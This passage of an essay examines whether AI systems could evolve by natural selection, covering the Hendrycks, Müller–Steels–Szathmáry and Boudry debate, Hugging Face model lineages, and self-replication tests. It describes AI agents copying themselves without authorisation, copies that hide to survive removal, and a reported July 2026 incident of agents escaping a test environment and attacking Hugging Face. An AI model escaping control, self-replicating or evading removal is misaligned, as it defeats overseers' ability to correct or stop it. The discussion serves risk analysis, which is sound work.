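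Patel objected that evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning, while training on text supplies knowledge. His reason was that human DNA, which he put at three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. The real figure is even smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, since DNA has three billion letters at two bits each.

Karpathy partly agreed. He replied that training on text gives a network knowledge but also teaches it general methods for learning from its context, because it learns to continue all kinds of patterns. He would like to keep those methods and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects makes models rely too much on what they remember. The ARC games suggest that the methods are real, since knowing facts is little help in a game without words. Nobody has yet shown that the methods can be separated from the knowledge.

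In the interview, Patel also relays an argument from the writer Gwern that may explain why evolution rarely produces learners like us. Gwern argues that learning has to be worth the resources it uses. If a problem stays the same for long enough, evolution can build the answer in, and if the problem matters too little, there's no point in learning to solve it. Karpathy adds that environments must therefore change quickly and unpredictably for learning to evolve. In the Beach world, the water always lay in the same direction, so an inherited habit was enough.

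Human writing also contains the results of cultural evolution. Patel cites the blogger Quintin Pope, who notes that people seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but took about 50,000 years to start farming, because they first had to build up knowledge over many generations. A language model gets that knowledge from its training text. Karpathy answered "Yes and no", because models don't yet have a culture of their own, in which they would write books for each other and build on them. The agents in *TerraLingua* wrote for each other, but they survived longer when they couldn't read those texts.

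These models show what is possible without evolving a population of machines, but they owe a great deal to evolution. Evolution probably helped give people even the basic ideas in the ARC games, such as solid objects and other creatures with goals, and a model can learn these ideas from what people have recorded.

AdA suggests what gradient training can do without human writing, but it was trained and tested only in XLand. Astra, which did train on human writing, learns new games quickly and can also write software and do advanced mathematics. The two systems also differ in size and in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that human writing gave Astra its wider range of abilities. But none of the agents that trained or evolved without human writing, from POET's walkers to the miners, has anything like that range.

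## Selection among AI systems in use

People download trained language models, adapt them to their own purposes and share the results. Some of these versions have many descendants, while others have none. Several biologists and philosophers have asked whether this is already evolution, and whether it could escape human control. Such evolution would start from systems that are already very capable, unlike the programs in Tierra or the miners on the beach.

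### From Hendrycks to evolvable AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will differ, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different work. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs that worked. Some agents will spread more than others. Hendrycks concluded that natural selection may come to shape AI more than its developers do, and that it will tend to produce "selfish" agents, which spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to.

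Suppose one AI system is easy to switch off, while another is so embedded in a company's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off. The second system is more likely to be running a year later, even if it does the job no better. Similarly, an agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than an agent that has to obey it.

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up the idea in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon, and they describe two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, as they do with AlphaEvolve. In an ecosystem scenario, variants spread by their own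 success in an open environment, and human control erodes. They warn that cheating and parasitism reliably evolve under those conditions even in very simple systems, as parasites did in Tierra.

They also suggest that the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve towards further complexity may be a more critical milestone to watch than human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being far simpler than they are.

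### Borrowed parts

Evolving AI systems might not have to wait for useful mutations. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking a gene from a distant lineage that already has it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that an AI system could do something similar if a language model predicted which abilities the system needed to survive and copy itself, then found code that provided them. In Avida, a program needed about 16 mutations to reach EQU, whereas an agent with internet access could copy a working version in one step.

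The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that borrowing is a reason to expect less from natural selection, because when improvements pass freely between lineages, the lineages mix and selection among them weakens. If one company gives its agents a better memory system and every rival copies it within a month, the inventor's agents gain very little from having had it first.

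Both sides can be right, because the memory system has spread everywhere. Borrowing weakens selection among whole AI systems but allows selection among their parts. This matters for adaptive integration because Tooby's argument depended on selection among whole bundles of programs. A part that moves easily between systems only has to be useful in most of them, so parts that work closely with one particular other part may spread less.

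### Dogs, cats and chess programs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, and has mostly produced tame animals because people killed the aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

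Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Dogs that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this test, AI is domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They also agree that AI systems could become a grave danger if they started to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time.

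Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animals gives false comfort. People control animals largely because people are cleverer. Selecting cows for the taste of their milk doesn't make them harder to fence in, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could weaken human control. Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI has a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so a company may select for obedience while a social media platform selects for whatever keeps users watching.

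Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people acting separately is still breeding. Medieval crops came from the separate decisions of thousands of farmers, and they were still domesticated. If a company makes an AI addictive, the purpose is the company's, as it was when tobacco companies designed cigarettes. He also points out that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control.

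The reply about breeders is convincing, but the chess programs are a poor comparison. A chess program can only choose moves, so it would be easy to control however well it played. An agent that writes code and uses the internet can do some of the things needed to copy itself.

### The premise that divides them

Boudry condensed his argument into a letter to PNAS, which appeared in July 2026 alongside *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Despite their disagreement, both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and both want to prevent the release of self-replicating agents.

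Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues on one premise, that people who breed AI for greater ability can go on deciding which systems leave copies. Boudry thinks they can, at least with anything like present methods. In his view, selecting for ability won't produce a drive to escape or dominate, because such a drive has to be programmed or else evolve through thousands of generations without a breeder. Müller and colleagues think people could lose control before any such evolution, because training alone could make a system able to deceive people and copy itself, and selection without a breeder could begin after that.

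One of their reasons is that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a system does something disastrous in one task out of a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if customers then give it 100 million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and temperament without knowing any genetics. That's true, but a developer may have released thousands of copies of a system before its first failure, whereas misjudging a puppy leaves a breeder with only one bad dog.

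Boudry's other answer is that AI systems don't have goals in the sense that animals do. A moth's false eyespots are deceptive because they help its genes to spread, but whether a language model is copied in future doesn't depend on whether it misleads a user. This is a good reason not to assume that today's models deceive people to survive. It doesn't settle whether copies could spread, though, because computer viruses spread without having goals. Boudry himself remarks that a virus can do harm without wanting to kill anyone. According to Boudry and Friederich, most computer viruses aren't a good example of evolution because their copies don't vary.

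If control did fail, trying to restore it could make matters worse, because imperfect removal selects for the copies that escape it. Suppose there are a billion copies of a program, and 1,000 of them happen to have a trait that helps them hide. Each round of removal deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait. After four rounds, about 10 ordinary copies and 60 copies with the trait are left, so a trait that began in one copy out of a million is now in most of the survivors. If those survivors multiply, the next round of removal will be much less effective.

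Boudry accepts this point and compares it to antibiotic resistance, but he expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Defenders have kept computer viruses under control for decades, and parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues reply that with so much at stake, regulators shouldn't wait for certainty, while Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too. They could still disagree about this policy question even if everyone agreed on how likely AI was to evolve.

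### Family trees on Hugging Face

The argument so far has relied mostly on analogies with dogs, bacteria and viruses, but there is also direct evidence about how AI models change as people copy them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share their work.

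Many of these records list a parent model. A developer can fine-tune an existing model by training it further, or quantise it by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Its 18 children included 13 quantised models and five fine-tuned ones. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

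Laufer and colleagues treated the information attached to a model as its DNA, including its licence, languages, task and the "model card" that describes it. Models from the same family had more in common than models picked at random, so these traits are inherited to some extent. But models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like that parent.

Random mutation would make siblings resemble their parent more than each other. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10 of them at random. Each child still shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they have usually changed different ones. If every child changes the same 10 traits in the same way, siblings share all 100 with each other and only 90 with the parent. Sibling models on Hugging Face resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, so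 their changes must tend to go in the same direction.

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | differs in 15% of about 320,000 cases, usually becoming less restrictive |
| Languages | from many to a few, most often English |
| Model card | about half as long, and more often written automatically |
| Task | differs in 23% of cases, often moving from basic text processing towards generating or classifying |

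Some of the new licences seem to break the terms of the old ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers want openness more than they fear legal trouble.

These records show variation and heredity, but they don't show that selection caused the trends. If every developer who fine-tuned a model dropped all its languages except English, English would come to dominate even if every model were fine-tuned equally often. The trend would then come from a bias in how new variants arise rather than from selection among them. Some of the bias may be in the model cards rather than the models, since fine-tuning software can fill in parts of a card automatically.

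Some models clearly have more children than others, but the study doesn't establish which traits are responsible. It also relies on developers' descriptions of their models and didn't test what the models could do. A model listed as English-only, for example, may still understand French. Researchers could learn much more by giving thousands of models in these families the same unfamiliar problems and checking whether the ones that did best also had the most descendants.

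### Copying without people

On Hugging Face, people still do the copying. An ecosystem scenario would need AI systems that could copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models in controlled environments on separate skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power. In its 2025 results, leading models completed many of these tasks but still struggled with some of the harder ones, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Passing separate tests is also much easier than surviving for long on real networks whose owners want to remove the intruder.

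Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite two later experiments, one in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and another in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. Copying would not start evolution unless the copies differed.

The differences could come from what an agent adds to its model. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) mentions an agent that rewrites its instructions, skills and memory as it runs. If it passed these on to its copies, they could differ even with the same weights. Rana and Singh propose checking AI systems for five properties that together would make evolution possible. An escaped agent would have all five, while the other cases in the table lack at least one outside the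 laboratory.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Models on Hugging Face | Escaped agent (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | only inside the experiment | no, people copy it | yes |
| What copies inherit | the agent's code | weights and settings | weights, instructions and memory |
| Source of variation | edits by a language model | changes by developers | its own edits and borrowed code |
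| What does the selecting | coding tests | people's choices | survival and copying |
| Access to the outside world | no | depends on the user | yes |

The table also helps with a disagreement about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues describe as a step closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose its coding tests and that none of its agents reproduce in the wild. He is right about the selection, but the system shows that agents can pass on changes they made to their own code.

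A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. This shows that agents can escape human control for a time. But acting together isn't evolution, and the attack lasted a few days, which gave selection little time to work.

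### Humans and AI as one individual

Müller and colleagues think that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution, a concept that Szathmáry developed with the biologist John Maynard Smith in the 1990s. A major transition changes either the units that evolve or the way they store and pass on information. In the origin of complex cells, for example, an ancient microbe took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The ancestors of mitochondria once reproduced separately, but mitochondria can no longer live alone, and selection acts on the cell as a whole.

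*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by the biologist Paul Rainey, distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level individual. Programs that evolved on their own would store their inheritance in a new way, but they wouldn't combine existing individuals into a new one, as happened when simpler cells merged to form the complex cell.

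In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that people and AI could come to depend on each other so much that they function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination. AI would then be more like a mitochondrion in a complex cell than like livestock or an escaped pest.

Dependence between people and AI systems is easy to achieve, but the combination would also have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits before selection could act on it. Nobody inherits an AI assistant the way children inherit mitochondria from their mothers. Millions of people share the same few models and switch when a better one comes out. If parents did leave their children an assistant shaped by decades of family life, and families with better assistants had more children who kept them, these conditions would begin to hold. Selection would still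 be extremely slow, because there are only three or four human generations in a century.

Even if this happened, we would learn little about whether machines can evolve adaptive integration, because the combination would have it from the start through its human half. The AI half might even lose abilities over time, as mitochondria have lost most of the genes that their ancestors needed to live independently because the rest of the cell now does that work.

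### Cheap, popular or able

Even if selection occurs among AI systems, it could favour something quite different from adaptive integration. While people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want. Some want systems that can handle a wide range of tasks. A company, for example, may pay a lot for an agent that can cope with unfamiliar software. Because the company judges the agent by all of its work, the agent's perception, memory and planning have to function together.

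But most jobs don't need this. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was one that detects explicit images. It doesn't need memory or goals, and adding them wouldn't increase its downloads. Most of Granite's children were quantised versions, whose main advantage is lower running costs. The fall in the number of listed languages also suggests that developers tend to make models more specialised, though it could partly reflect careless record-keeping. An AI product can also succeed because it flatters its users or because replacing it is inconvenient.

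Even when broader systems win, market selection has so far acted on only a few generations of models, and it has mostly determined which gradient-trained models stay in use.

The amount of computing that intelligence requires would matter even more in an ecosystem scenario. An agent whose model needs ten times as much computing as a rival's has to obtain more than ten times as much computing to leave more copies. If its extra ability brings in only five times as much, the simpler rival will spread twice as fast. Tierra's parasites succeeded by leaving out code they could get from other programs, and an escaped AI system might do well by leaving out most of its knowledge.

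One reason to expect the opposite is that changing surroundings favour learning, as Karpathy noted, and people trying to remove an escaped agent would keep changing its surroundings. An agent that could work out new defences might survive where a fixed program wouldn't. However, bacteria have kept up with new antibiotics without brains, by being numerous and borrowing genes. Escaped programs could do the same if copying and borrowing took few enough resources. Any adaptive integration they had inherited from a language model might then disappear, as eyes did in fish that moved into dark caves.
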